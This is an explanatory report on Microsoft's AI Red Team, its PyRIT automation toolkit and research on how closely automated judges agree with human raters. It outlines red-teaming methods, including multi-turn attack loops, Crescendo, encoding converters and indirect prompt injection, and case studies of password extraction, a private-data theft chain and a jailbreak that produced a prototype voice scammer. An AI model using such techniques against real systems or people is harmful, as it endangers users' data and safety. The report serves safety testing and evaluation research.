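# Microsoft's AI Red Team on why testing AI systems still needs people

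## What does Microsoft's AI Red Team do, and what has it automated?

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user, to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for authorised break-ins, in which they attack a company's network and report how they got in. Attacking a chatbot often takes no code. The tester types a message, reads the reply and tries again in other words. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse.

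Microsoft officially established its AI Red Team in 2018. The team attacks the company's AI products before release to find security breaches, such as a system leaking private data, and what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, meaning harmful content or unfair treatment. These harms can reach users without a security breach. The team also looks for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a Talk Python podcast interview with Tori Westerhoff, the team's head of operations, and Roman Lutz, one of its engineers.

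*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team's own account of its work, reports over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. At about the same time, the team said it had used PyRIT, its automation toolkit, in more than 100 operations. These figures conflict, because the team cannot have used PyRIT in more operations than it carried out. It may have counted products in one place and operations in the other, but that is a guess.

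*Lessons* also argues that automation widens coverage but that people should stay involved. What that means in practice depends a good deal on which tasks the team has automated.

### Why testing by hand stopped being enough

Part of the reason is that Microsoft put generative AI into more and more of its products, and each needed testing. Microsoft described the problem more fully in February 2024, when it released PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool) as open-source software. Testers of older machine learning systems had looked mainly for security failures, but testers of generative systems have to look for responsible AI harms at the same time. Generative systems also vary widely in form. Some are standalone chatbots, others are features inside existing applications, and some take in speech, images or video as well as text.

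A tester has to try several strategies, several times each, to look for a single risk (such as violent content) through a single channel (such as a chat window in a browser). If a product has ten harm categories and three kinds of input, trying ten strategies five times each takes 1,500 conversations. The team may have to repeat them all for a new version of the model.

The repeats are necessary because the same input can produce different outputs. Repeating an attack on conventional software usually gives the same result, but a language model picks its words partly at random, and the software around it may also handle the same request differently each time. A single refusal is therefore little evidence that the model will refuse again. If a prompt produces harmful content in one reply out of a hundred, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts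 is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one attempt, about 63% for 100, and 95% only at around 300. Few testers would send the same message 300 times by hand, yet in a product with millions of users a failure that rare could happen every day. *Lessons* therefore includes estimating how often a failure occurs as one use of testing at scale.

Microsoft released an automation tool called Counterfit in 2021 for classical machine learning models, but the team found that it did not suit generative ones. PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, and the team added features as it tested more kinds of systems.

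### The parts of PyRIT

PyRIT is a framework made up of six kinds of parts. An operator, the person who plans and runs a red teaming operation, combines them to suit the job.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Memory | Stores messages, replies and scores in a database, so that the operator can analyse or share them later |
| Targets | Connect PyRIT to the model or product under test, and to the models it uses for attacking and scoring |
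| Converters | Change a prompt before it goes out, for example by translating it, encoding it or swapping letters for digits |
| Datasets | Hold the starting prompts, either as fixed texts or as templates that cover many harm categories |
| Scorers | Label the target's reply by rule, by classifier or by language model |
| Orchestrators | Run the attack, passing messages between the other parts in the right order |

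The 2024 announcement listed only five of these components, omitting converters, and the current documentation uses the term "attacks" where earlier versions used "orchestrators". Operators can build anything from a simple attack that converts a list of prompts and sends them to an elaborate one that may use half a dozen models to draft and refine a single attack over many turns.

Song (2026) writes in *Scoring Scorers*, a post on the team's blog, that PyRIT at first scored outputs by simple string matching, checking whether a password appeared or treating the word "Sorry" as the sign of a refusal. This did not work for harder cases, so the team began using model judges, which are language models that read a reply and label it according to written criteria. A judge can give a true-or-false answer on whether the reply met the attack's objective, or it can grade the harm, usually on a scale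 from 1 to 5 that PyRIT then converts to a fraction. The team has since begun to measure these judges against human labels.

### One attack, turn by turn

Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes the basic multi-turn attack in PyRIT as a loop between two models, with a scorer that evaluates the replies. A person makes most of the important decisions before the loop starts. The operator chooses the target and writes the objective, which states what the attack should get the target to do. The operator also chooses the attacker model, the language model that will write the messages, and its standing instructions. An attacker model without content filters works best, because an ordinary one may refuse to write attacks. The operator then chooses the scorer, the question it must answer about each reply, and a limit on the number of turns. The default limit is ten, according to Microsoft's reference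 page for this attack, *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*.

Once the operator starts the run, the attacker model writes an opening message. PyRIT applies any converters and sends the message to the target, the target replies, and the scorer labels the reply. If the label is "true", the attack ends and counts as a success. Otherwise, the attacker model writes another message based on that reply, and the cycle repeats until the attack succeeds or runs out of turns.

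Another multi-turn attack, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and escalates in small steps. If the target refuses, PyRIT rewinds the attacker model's memory and tries a different approach. Tree of Attacks with Pruning follows several lines of conversation and drops the weak ones. Multi-turn attacks tend to draw out harmful replies more reliably than single messages do, but they need more requests, and adaptive ones also need a second model.

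The loop can run without a person, but the team also built components that let one step in. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Converter* describes one that shows the operator each message the attacker model has written before it is sent. The operator can send it unchanged, rewrite it or put it through a converter. Microsoft's *Human in the Loop Scoring* describes another that has a person label the reply, for cases where automated scoring may not be reliable. Microsoft's reference documentation shows that the person could also edit an existing score or have the reply scored again.

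Deciding the score is probably the more important of the two interventions, because the score also determines whether the attack continues. A mistaken "true" ends the conversation even though the attack hasn't succeeded. If the mistake is a "false", the attacker model keeps going after it has succeeded, and PyRIT may end up recording a failure.

Microsoft's guide *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* now lists the message-review component and an older graphical scoring tool as deprecated, with removal planned for version 0.13.0, and directs users to CoPyRIT, an interface that runs in the browser. There, instead of reviewing messages inside an automated loop, the operator types messages to the target directly and can branch off from any reply to try another continuation. The operator can also sort past attacks by outcome (success, failure or undetermined) and reopen them.

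After the run, someone still has to read what PyRIT has flagged and decide which findings are real and how much they matter. In its 2024 announcement, Microsoft said the tool shows "hot spots" for a professional to explore, and that this professional is "always in control of the strategy and execution". That is a fair description of strategy, but it is less clearly true of execution, because an operator can let an attack run from the first message to the last label without looking at it, and has little choice when there are several thousand prompts.

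### Gandalf, Phi-3 and a Copilot

Gandalf is an online game from the security company Lakera in which the player tries to talk a chatbot into giving away the password it guards. Each level is harder than the last. The first release of PyRIT included a demonstration on Gandalf. In the team's proof of concept, PyRIT used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to play the game and passed the first four of ten levels.

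However, the operator's objective already contained the tactic that the attacker model used. The team had automated the wording of the messages and the adjustment to each reply, but not the choice of tactic. Scoring is also unusually easy in Gandalf because a program can check whether a password is right, which is not possible for most responsible AI harms. The result shows that the loop works, but not whether an attacker model could have found the tactic unaided. A score from GPT-4o is also weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

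The team spent six weeks testing Phi-3, a family of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024, using over a thousand prompts across 15 harm categories. People ran the more skilled multi-turn attacks by hand. PyRIT could already automate at least one method of that kind, so the lack of a tool does not fully explain the choice. Automating a technique evidently did not mean that the team would rely on the automated version in a release test.

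The clearest gain in speed was in an exercise on one of Microsoft's Copilot AI assistants. The team picked one harm category, generated several thousand malicious prompts and had PyRIT score all the replies. By Microsoft's own estimate, this took hours instead of weeks. Much of the time saved must have come from the scoring, since one person spending a minute per reply would need 50 hours to score 3,000 replies. The exercise is good evidence for Microsoft's claim that PyRIT gets through far more material than a team could by hand. But the announcement doesn't give the number of failures found, or how many of the scorer's labels a person would have overturned, so it doesn't show how useful the results were.

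### From the team's toolkit to a product

Microsoft has since turned the automated part into a service for its customers. In April, Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview in Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The customer points the service at a model or an application. A language model that Microsoft fine-tuned for the purpose writes attacks, PyRIT supplies strategies for disguising them, and automated evaluators score the replies. The customer receives a scorecard based on the attack success rate, which here means the share of attack attempts that reach their objective. At launch, the recommended attacks were single-turn and graded as easy, moderate or difficult.

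The scorecard is meant to help a customer decide whether a system is ready for release. In the same announcement, Microsoft advised customers to use automated tools to find potential risks and then have expert human teams analyse them. But a company without such experts can still run the scan, and Microsoft pitched the service partly at teams new to AI safety.

In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) extended the service to agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions on a user's behalf. An agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its text, so the new tests check whether it leaks sensitive data it can access, takes actions its owner has prohibited, or strays from its task and rules. To test for leaks, the service simulates the agent's tools and fills them with made-up sensitive data. It also hides malicious instructions in a document or a tool's output, an attack called indirect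 prompt injection, and measures whether the agent carries them out.

The same release let users start a run without writing code. It also added a step in which a person must confirm, and may change, the service's draft list of prohibited and high-risk actions, so that the tests reflect the organisation's own policies. Companies differ on whether an agent may change a password or make a payment without approval, and no general-purpose model could work out a company's policy from the agent alone.

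Microsoft also uses the same techniques during software development. Its RAMPART testing framework, built on PyRIT, lets engineers test an agent while they are still building it. They write the tests much as they would any other software test. PyRIT is still the tool for security researchers who probe a finished system from the outside.

PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, Rubinlake's outside appraisal for prospective users. In the numbering scheme Microsoft follows, 1.0.0 is the first "stable" release, and before it anything could change at any time. PyRIT's release guidelines also require maintainers to update the accuracy figures for its scorers before each release. Existing users had to convert earlier scripts and saved results because version 1.0 dropped older programming interfaces and changed how PyRIT stores its records.

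The package has since reached version 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on the Python Package Index describes a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, the CoPyRIT interface, and the underlying framework for people who want to build their own attacks. It lists "human-led testing" alongside automated scans and adaptive multi-turn attacks, so a project that began as a way to automate manual probing now also provides a workspace for it. Rubinlake warns in its appraisal that the scores vary between runs and include false positives that someone has to review, and that choosing objectives, targets and scorers takes security expertise.

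## What does the team say only people can do?

When Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, it wrote that the toolkit "is not a replacement for manual red teaming" because testers often have to probe by hand to find blind spots. Microsoft gave no example of a blind spot, but the way PyRIT works suggests what it meant. An operator supplies the first harmful prompts and the tool generates more from them, so a harm that nobody thought of may stay untested however many prompts the tool sends.

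The team made the argument at length in January 2025, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. In Lesson 4, the team argues for automation, mainly because it increases coverage. The team also expects PyRIT to improve as AI does, because the tool uses current models to write attacks and score replies. In Lesson 5, the team writes that tools such as PyRIT are useful, but that nobody should use them "with the intention of taking the human out of the loop".

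These two lessons are a little at odds. If better models improve PyRIT's attacks and scoring, they might also take over some of the work that Lesson 5 gives to people. The team doesn't discuss this. How much it matters depends on why the work needs people, which the team explains by naming three tasks and three kinds of competence.

### Choosing risks, attacking whole systems and defining new harms

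The team says that prioritising risks, designing attacks on whole systems and defining new categories of harm "require human judgment and creativity". It describes each task in an earlier lesson.

The team prioritises risks by starting from the damage a product could do and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. It asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read Base64, a way of encoding text, won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for that attack wastes time. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do much more harm. An operator testing the second product therefore has to know something about hospitals as well as models.

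In one operation, the team attacked a whole system in three steps. It first used prompts in a low-resource language, one with little text for models to learn from, to identify the system's internal Python functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system write a script that ran those functions. Finally, it executed the code and extracted private user data. People wrote the injections by hand. PyRIT's basic loop doesn't look for routes like this, because the weakness lies in how the parts of the system connect.

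Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure only harms that somebody has already defined, so they can miss new categories of harm. The team gives the example of persuasion. It wrote a jailbreak that assured a leading model that no user would come to harm and described tactics for persuading a victim. It then connected the model to speech recognition and speech synthesis software so that the model could hold a spoken conversation. This produced a working prototype of an automated scammer. The team reports no success rate, so the case shows that someone could build such a system but not how many people it would fool.

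All three are good descriptions of skilled work by people, but they don't show that a model with the same access would have failed, because the team doesn't report testing one. Defining new harms is somewhat different. A model could suggest adding automated persuasion to the list of harms, but whether Microsoft should treat it as one is partly a decision about values, which a more capable model wouldn't necessarily settle.

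### Expertise, culture and emotion

Lesson 5 gives three more reasons for needing people, starting with subject matter expertise. The team found that models used as judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In "multiple operations", neither the team's own operators nor a model could assess some content, so the team called in specialists. It doesn't say how many operations this involved, which models it tried or how often specialists disagreed with them.

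The operators couldn't assess this content either. A security engineer may be no better than a model at telling whether instructions for making a toxin would work. The team's experience therefore supports bringing in experts, but it doesn't suggest that just anyone could do the job.

The second reason is cultural competence. Most AI research takes place in Western settings, and language models are trained and tested for safety mainly in English. The team's one experiment partly eases this concern. The team tested Phi-3.5, a family of multilingual models from Microsoft, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the models' post-training, the later stage that teaches a model what to refuse, only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other languages.

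The experiment covers only part of the worry, though. Chinese, Spanish and Dutch all have plenty of text online, and the team leaves open whether the result holds for languages with less. Its own attack through a low-resource language suggests it may not. The team also leaves open how testers should redefine harm for different political and cultural settings. A model could refuse in Dutch everything it refuses in English and still miss an insult that only a Dutch reader would recognise. The experiment also measured how safe the models were, not whether a person or a machine is better at testing them.

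The team's third reason for needing people is emotional intelligence, where it thinks the human element is perhaps most evident. For example, testers can ask how people might interpret a reply in different contexts, or "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" In the accompanying case study, the team played users in distress in multi-turn conversations. One user had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice, and a third expressed an intention to self-harm. None of them was trying to break the chatbot, so a search for jailbreaks could easily miss the harm.

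The team was also working with colleagues at Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for this kind of testing. The guidelines include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms to the user, grouped by severity. The team reports no results from the conversations, so it is hard to know what its operators noticed that a model judge would have missed.

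The guidelines also complicate the argument that only people can do this work. A model judge works from written criteria, much like the scenarios, examples and levels of severity in the guidelines. If the guidelines are clear enough for different red teamers to reach the same verdict, a model might be able to do some of the scoring too, although Microsoft would still have needed the psychologists to write them.

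People also labelled the images in a Lesson 6 case study on gender bias. To test whether a text-to-image generator reproduced stereotypes, the team wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders by hand.

The repetition matters because one picture of a female secretary isn't enough to show bias. If the generator were equally likely to draw a woman or a man, about 97% of such batches would contain between 18 and 32 female secretaries. A batch with 45 would be strong evidence of bias, but one with 29 would not. The team shows four of the images and gives no totals. Labelling the images is probably the easiest part to automate. It took more judgement to suspect the stereotype, write a prompt that might expose it and decide that a lopsided result was harmful.

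### Three claims in one lesson

Lesson 5 mixes three claims: that today's models judge some things badly, that some judgements need a human however good the models become, and that people should stay in charge.

| Claim | Where the team makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models judge some things badly | Model judges are "less reliable" in specialised fields; models' training and safety tests are mostly in English | A newer model that judges as well as the experts do |
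| Some judgements need a human in principle | Specialised content "can be accurately evaluated only by subject matter experts"; "only human operators can assess the full range of interactions" | A model that does the same work well, or an argument that nothing in the work depends on being human |
| People ought to stay in charge | Nobody should use the tools to take people out of the loop; people from diverse backgrounds "should" develop the tests for other cultures | An argument that no person needs to answer for the result |

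The team makes the first two claims in a single sentence about expertise, saying that model judges are less reliable in specialised fields and that only experts can evaluate those fields accurately. The claim about model judges describes the models of 2024 and could go out of date. The claim about experts has no time limit, but the team bases both on the same experience, which supports only the claim about model judges.

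The claim that a human is needed in principle is hard to defend for medicine or weapons. Whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work depends on chemistry, not on who checks it. The claim is more plausible for emotional reactions, because testers who judge whether a reply makes them uncomfortable are reporting their own response. A model might predict that response accurately, but somebody would have to check its predictions against real people from time to time, which is much less work than having a person read every reply.

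In Lesson 5, the team argues for keeping people involved because they can do things that models can't. It doesn't argue there that people ought to stay in charge even if models were better at every part of the job. That claim could also be right, since a company might want a named person to answer for the decision to release a product.

Microsoft's own summaries changed the strength of these claims. In its security blog post on the paper, Microsoft wrote that red teaming "can't be automated entirely". The post says tests for other cultures "can be developed only" by people of diverse backgrounds, where the paper says such people "should" develop them. The post stays close to the paper on expertise, saying that models are less reliable in specialised fields than at spotting hate speech, and that those fields "require subject matter experts". In a summary for business readers, Microsoft wrote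 that human judgement "remains essential" for many parts of the work, which leaves room for that to change. SecurityWeek's *AI Won't Take This Job* went further than the paper and both summaries, attributing to Microsoft's researchers the view that machines can't replicate human expertise, cultural awareness and emotional intelligence.

All of the evidence in *Lessons* is practitioner experience, which the team illustrates with five case studies. Experience from more than 80 operations is good evidence that a kind of failure exists. It is much weaker evidence that people find more than automation does, because showing that takes a controlled comparison, and *Lessons* doesn't include one. The team could have given experts and an automated attacker the same product, objectives and amount of time, and had specialists judge the findings without knowing their source. The team also has an interest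 in both sides of the question, since it does the manual testing and builds the automated tool.

### A boundary that moves

Two members of the team, Tori Westerhoff and Roman Lutz, gave a more flexible account on Talk Python in August 2025. Westerhoff said operators start with a hypothesis about which attacks will work on a new model, use PyRIT to try those attacks quickly, and then send people to the "soft spots". When someone finds a technique that works reliably, the team builds it into PyRIT. Many of the converters began this way, and the team was starting to do the same with personas and methods of social engineering (manipulating a target as a con artist would).

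On this account, people handle whatever is new, and PyRIT automates it once they have worked out how to do it. The tool's history supports this better than it supports a fixed list of things only humans can do, but it doesn't show how long people will remain better at new work.

Lutz gave a practical reason for having people score replies, especially with a new system or a vague category of harm. Lutz argued that a score that is 80% accurate is "just not useful" because someone still has to go through everything by hand. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 replies are harmful and that a scorer labels 80% of the harmful replies and 80% of the harmless ones correctly. It will flag 24 harmful replies and 594 harmless ones, and miss six harmful ones. An operator who reads only the flagged replies saves a lot of time but never sees those six. This argument weakens as scorers become more accurate.

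A month earlier, on the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Westerhoff explained that the team plans its testing for each product according to what the system can access and how far people trust it. As part of this, the operator has to imagine how people could use or misuse the product and then act it out, which Westerhoff called "almost mechanizing empathy". The phrase fits the distressed-user case well. It also suggests that the team can turn empathy into a method, which makes it sound less like a permanent barrier to automation.

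Protecting red teamers' well-being is a reason to take people out of some of the work. The team acknowledges in Lesson 5 that red teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material, and it recommends mental health support and a way to disengage. On Talk Python, Westerhoff said PyRIT helps spare staff from reading thousands or hundreds of thousands of harmful outputs. Qian, Chandhiramowuli, Dabbish and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, made the problem the subject of an academic workshop. The organisers, who included a co-author of *Lessons*, wanted ways to scale up red teaming while protecting the expertise and well-being of the people who do it. Among other things, they proposed calibrating automated tests against human experts.

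### Looking outside Microsoft

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's leader, told CSO Online in *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that the team now included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Their expertise closely matches the three grounds in Lesson 5. Hiring them shows that Microsoft believed the argument enough to pay for it, but doesn't show that they find things a model would miss.

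Siva Kumar also recalled that the team's earlier attacks stopped working when GPT-4 arrived, and that it had to rebuild its tools and methods. This is another example of needing people when the technology changes. But some of the creativity involved is common. Siva Kumar said the team also imitates "a teenager with a potty mouth", and according to the article, curious users with no particular expertise found many of the most significant jailbreaks. In the same article, Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, expected AI to become such an ordinary part of all red teaming that nobody would mention it.

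On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. In Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar wrote that the AI Red Team has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of outside specialists. These specialists can join in red teaming where the team lacks knowledge of a language, a culture, a technical field or a type of attack. Siva Kumar wrote that outside expertise is no longer an extra and that "in many cases, it is essential".

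The 2026 announcement takes up a question that *Lessons* left open, about how to adapt the team's methods to other languages and cultures and whether people from many backgrounds could contribute. In 2025 the team argued that people can do things automation can't, but the announcement is about what outsiders know that Microsoft's own staff don't, and it doesn't discuss automated testing. A team could agree with all of it and still want to automate as much as possible, using the specialists to write test scenarios and check the scores.

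The gifts are modest and come without conditions. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) puts the University of Washington's gift at $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. The labs are free to continue their own research, so the money may produce useful methods without adding any testers to a Microsoft operation. The specialist network would test the argument more directly, but Microsoft said it was still building the network and gave no findings from it.

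Microsoft was much keener on autonomy in other announcements that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes Project Perception, in which "red agents" look for ways to attack customers' systems, and a new lab whose mission includes moving towards "autonomous security research". These projects deal mainly with conventional security, where Microsoft has a better case for letting machines work alone. The team pointed out in Lesson 6 that the severity of a traditional security flaw is usually straightforward to assess. A tester can often confirm a break-in by repeating it, but can't establish that a chatbot's reply to a grieving user was harmful just by getting the same reply again.

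## How closely do automated judges match human judgement?

In *Lessons*, the AI Red Team wrote that model judges can handle simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields. The team gave no figures then, but it had some by April 2026 because it had spent months building a set of human-labelled replies to test PyRIT's scorers against.

Song says this work began because scorers flagged off-topic replies and harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content wrapped in disclaimers and polite words. To find out how often this happened, team members and expert vendors collected several hundred prompts and replies and graded them by the scorers' criteria. For true-or-false scorers, PyRIT treats the majority vote of the human labellers as the right answer.

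### What PyRIT's figures mean in practice

Accuracy is the share of replies where the scorer agrees with the human label. Precision is the share of the scorer's "true" labels that are correct, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of real successes that the scorer catches.

Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* guide reports 84.8% accuracy, 0.79 precision and 0.94 recall for one scorer that uses GPT-4o only to check whether the target refused. The scorer counts every other reply as a successful attack, even if the target changed the subject. This probably explains why it produces more false alarms than missed successes.

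Microsoft doesn't publish the counts behind these figures. The counts and false positive rate below are calculated from the published figures, which fit a set of 376 replies. In that set, people marked 187 replies as successful attacks, and the scorer caught 176 of them and missed 11. Of the other 189, it cleared 143 and wrongly flagged 46, a false positive rate of 24%.

About half of those replies were real successes, but the share could be much lower in a release test of a well-defended product. Suppose that 50 replies out of 1,000 are real successes and that the scorer makes errors at the same rates. It would flag about 278 replies, of which 47 would be real successes. Precision would fall from 79% to 17% because a much larger share of the replies would be harmless, and the scorer would wrongly flag some of them.

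An operator who reads only the flagged replies would skip nearly three-quarters of the replies and miss about three real failures. Lutz's objection to scorers of about this accuracy seems too harsh when they are used only to choose which replies a person reads. But if nobody reads the flagged replies, the team would report an attack success rate of 28% when the true rate is 5%.

Microsoft also lists a stricter GPT-4o scorer, in which the model directly answers a true-or-false question about the reply. It has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.70. By the same method, it would flag about 114 of the 1,000 replies, including 35 real failures, and miss 15 others. The operator would have much less to read but would miss five times as many real failures.

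False alarms matter more in a multi-turn attack, because the attack ends at the first "true" label. If each of ten harmless replies had an independent 24% chance of being wrongly labelled "true", PyRIT would record about 94% of failed attacks as successes. The real figure should be lower, since the scorer is unlikely to mislabel replies from a target that flatly refuses every time, but some recorded successes will still be scorer errors.

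In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal found this on a large scale. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also reports that replies become rarer as the human harm score rises, which fits the counts. One of the attacks can try a request up to 10,000 times and keep the reply a judge rates as most harmful, which gives it many chances to find a harmless reply that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

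The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the same replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. That result probably understates how well judges perform in ordinary use, because one judge had already misjudged every harmless reply in the selection, and the four tested were older models trained specifically for safety classification rather than current general-purpose models.

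### Violence and cyber exploits

For scorers that grade harm on a scale, Microsoft reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after correcting for chance. The correction matters when most replies are harmless. Two people who each pick 95% of replies at random and label them harmless will agree about 90% of the time. Alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Microsoft calls 0.8 or more strong and anything below 0.6 weak.

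The combined alpha for GPT-4o and the human labellers is 0.85 for violence but only 0.49 for cyber exploits. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores differ from the human ones by an average of 0.16 for violence and 0.34 for exploits. The difference for exploits is more than one step on the five-point scale underlying the scores.

This is the pattern the team described in *Lessons*, but it is less clear than it looks because the combined alpha includes disagreement among the people as well as between the people and the model. Microsoft's guide doesn't give the labellers' own agreement on exploits, so the low figure could mean that GPT-4o judges exploits badly, that the labellers disagreed about them, or both. PyRIT's *Scorer Evaluations*, an older demonstration, shows that disagreement among labellers is a realistic explanation. Three people labelled a small sample of hate speech, which the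 team gives as an example of a simple case, and reached an alpha of only 0.66 with one another and 0.68 with the model included.

The figures are also old for a fast-moving field. Of the ten true-or-false scorers in Microsoft's guide, the five ranked highest all use GPT-4o or a variant of it, so the figures can't show whether a current model would do better.

### Conversations about mental health

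Mental health is a good test of the team's argument because judging a reply requires both specialist knowledge and a sense of how a distressed person might react to it.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found that model judges agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk. Three licensed clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user towards human help. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77. Four model judges given the same criteria scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' consensus.

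A consensus is easier to agree with than one clinician because it evens out individual differences. A fairer test is to add the model to the group as another rater. When Bentley and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, alpha fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. The automated judges did worse on the most serious cases, missing 15% to 23% of the ratings in which clinicians saw a high potential for harm. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, missed the fewest, although its overall agreement was no better than GPT-4o's. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so an outside replication would be useful.

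The choice of judge mattered more in a study of replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. Two people answered them for 64 replies, and their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 against the labels the two settled on together, while Kimi K2 scored only 0.56. A majority vote of three models scored 0.74, so several judges together did no better than the best one. Because the models applied criteria written with experts, the study doesn't show whether they would reach an expert's judgement without them.

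*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reported a less favourable result. Three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges rated ten replies to each of 1,000 conversations. The model judges ranked the chatbots much as the experts did on guidance and informativeness, with consistency between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1, but on safety it was only 0.26 to 0.69. The model judges also rated empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, so they may overrate chatbots that sound warm.

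The safety result is harder to interpret because the experts gave almost every chatbot an average between 4.5 and 5, so small differences can change the ranking. The judges' average safety scores were only 0.1 to 0.25 of a point too high.

The three studies differ most in what they asked the judges to do. A judge can check the text to see whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, although it took clinicians to decide that it should. Rating empathy from 1 to 5 requires much more interpretation. This suggests the wording of the criteria may matter as much as how specialised the field is.

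### Medicine and biology

Model judges also did fairly well on general medical conversations. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, a panel of models scored within one point of licensed clinicians between 79% and 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating. The clinicians agreed with one another no more often than that. Agreement within one point is a loose standard, though. It was also lowest on clinical safety, where the models scored almost one point lower than the clinicians on average. Scoring too strictly is safer than scoring too leniently, but it gives human reviewers more false alarms to read.

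Omissions may be harder for automated judges to assess. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, leaves open whether a model can judge an answer's completeness as well as a skilled clinician can. A judge can compare what an answer says with its criteria, but noticing a missing warning requires knowing that the answer should have included it.

There is much less evidence about biological weapons, one of the team's main examples of a field that needs experts. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used a model to grade answers to questions about biological threats. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific helped write the questions and grading criteria, and OpenAI checked the grader against "a trusted biosecurity expert" and adjusted it. In describing this check, OpenAI doesn't say how closely the grader and the expert agreed, and a comparison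 with one expert can't show how much experts differ from each other.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, would require developers to state whether they had checked an automated grader against experts. To meet the standard in full, they would also have to report how well the grader agreed with the experts, or explain why they hadn't checked.

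In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, the researchers, who are specialists themselves, prefer fully automatic scoring, then a validated model judge, and leave scoring by experts for "the worst case". They still need experts to design the tests, but they want to run them on many models, which is difficult if an expert has to read every result.

### Language and culture

Studies in Indian languages give some evidence that model judges can work outside English. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers and a model judge labelled replies as safe or unsafe, and their kappa was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. Agreement was lower in *IndicSafe* (2026), where 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 replies and GPT-4o reached an average kappa of 0.64. These annotators could also choose "refusal" or "ambiguous", which gave them and the model more ways to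 disagree. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the average to 0.67.

These results show that a model can apply a safety policy in Hindi, but not that it would notice something that offends only people in one country. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers that kind of harm in ten countries. Models proposed the topics and wrote the questions. Two native speakers from each country, who had lived there for at least 15 years, then removed questions that were unnatural or didn't fit, and rated how specific the rest were to the country. In effect, people decided what the test counted as a local harm before a model judge scored any answers.

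Model judges don't agree with one another about culture either. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether the same replies were safe, helpful, culturally sensitive and so on. For English replies to requests about violence and other overt harms, the judges' agreement (alpha) was 0.60 on safety but only 0.03 on cultural sensitivity.

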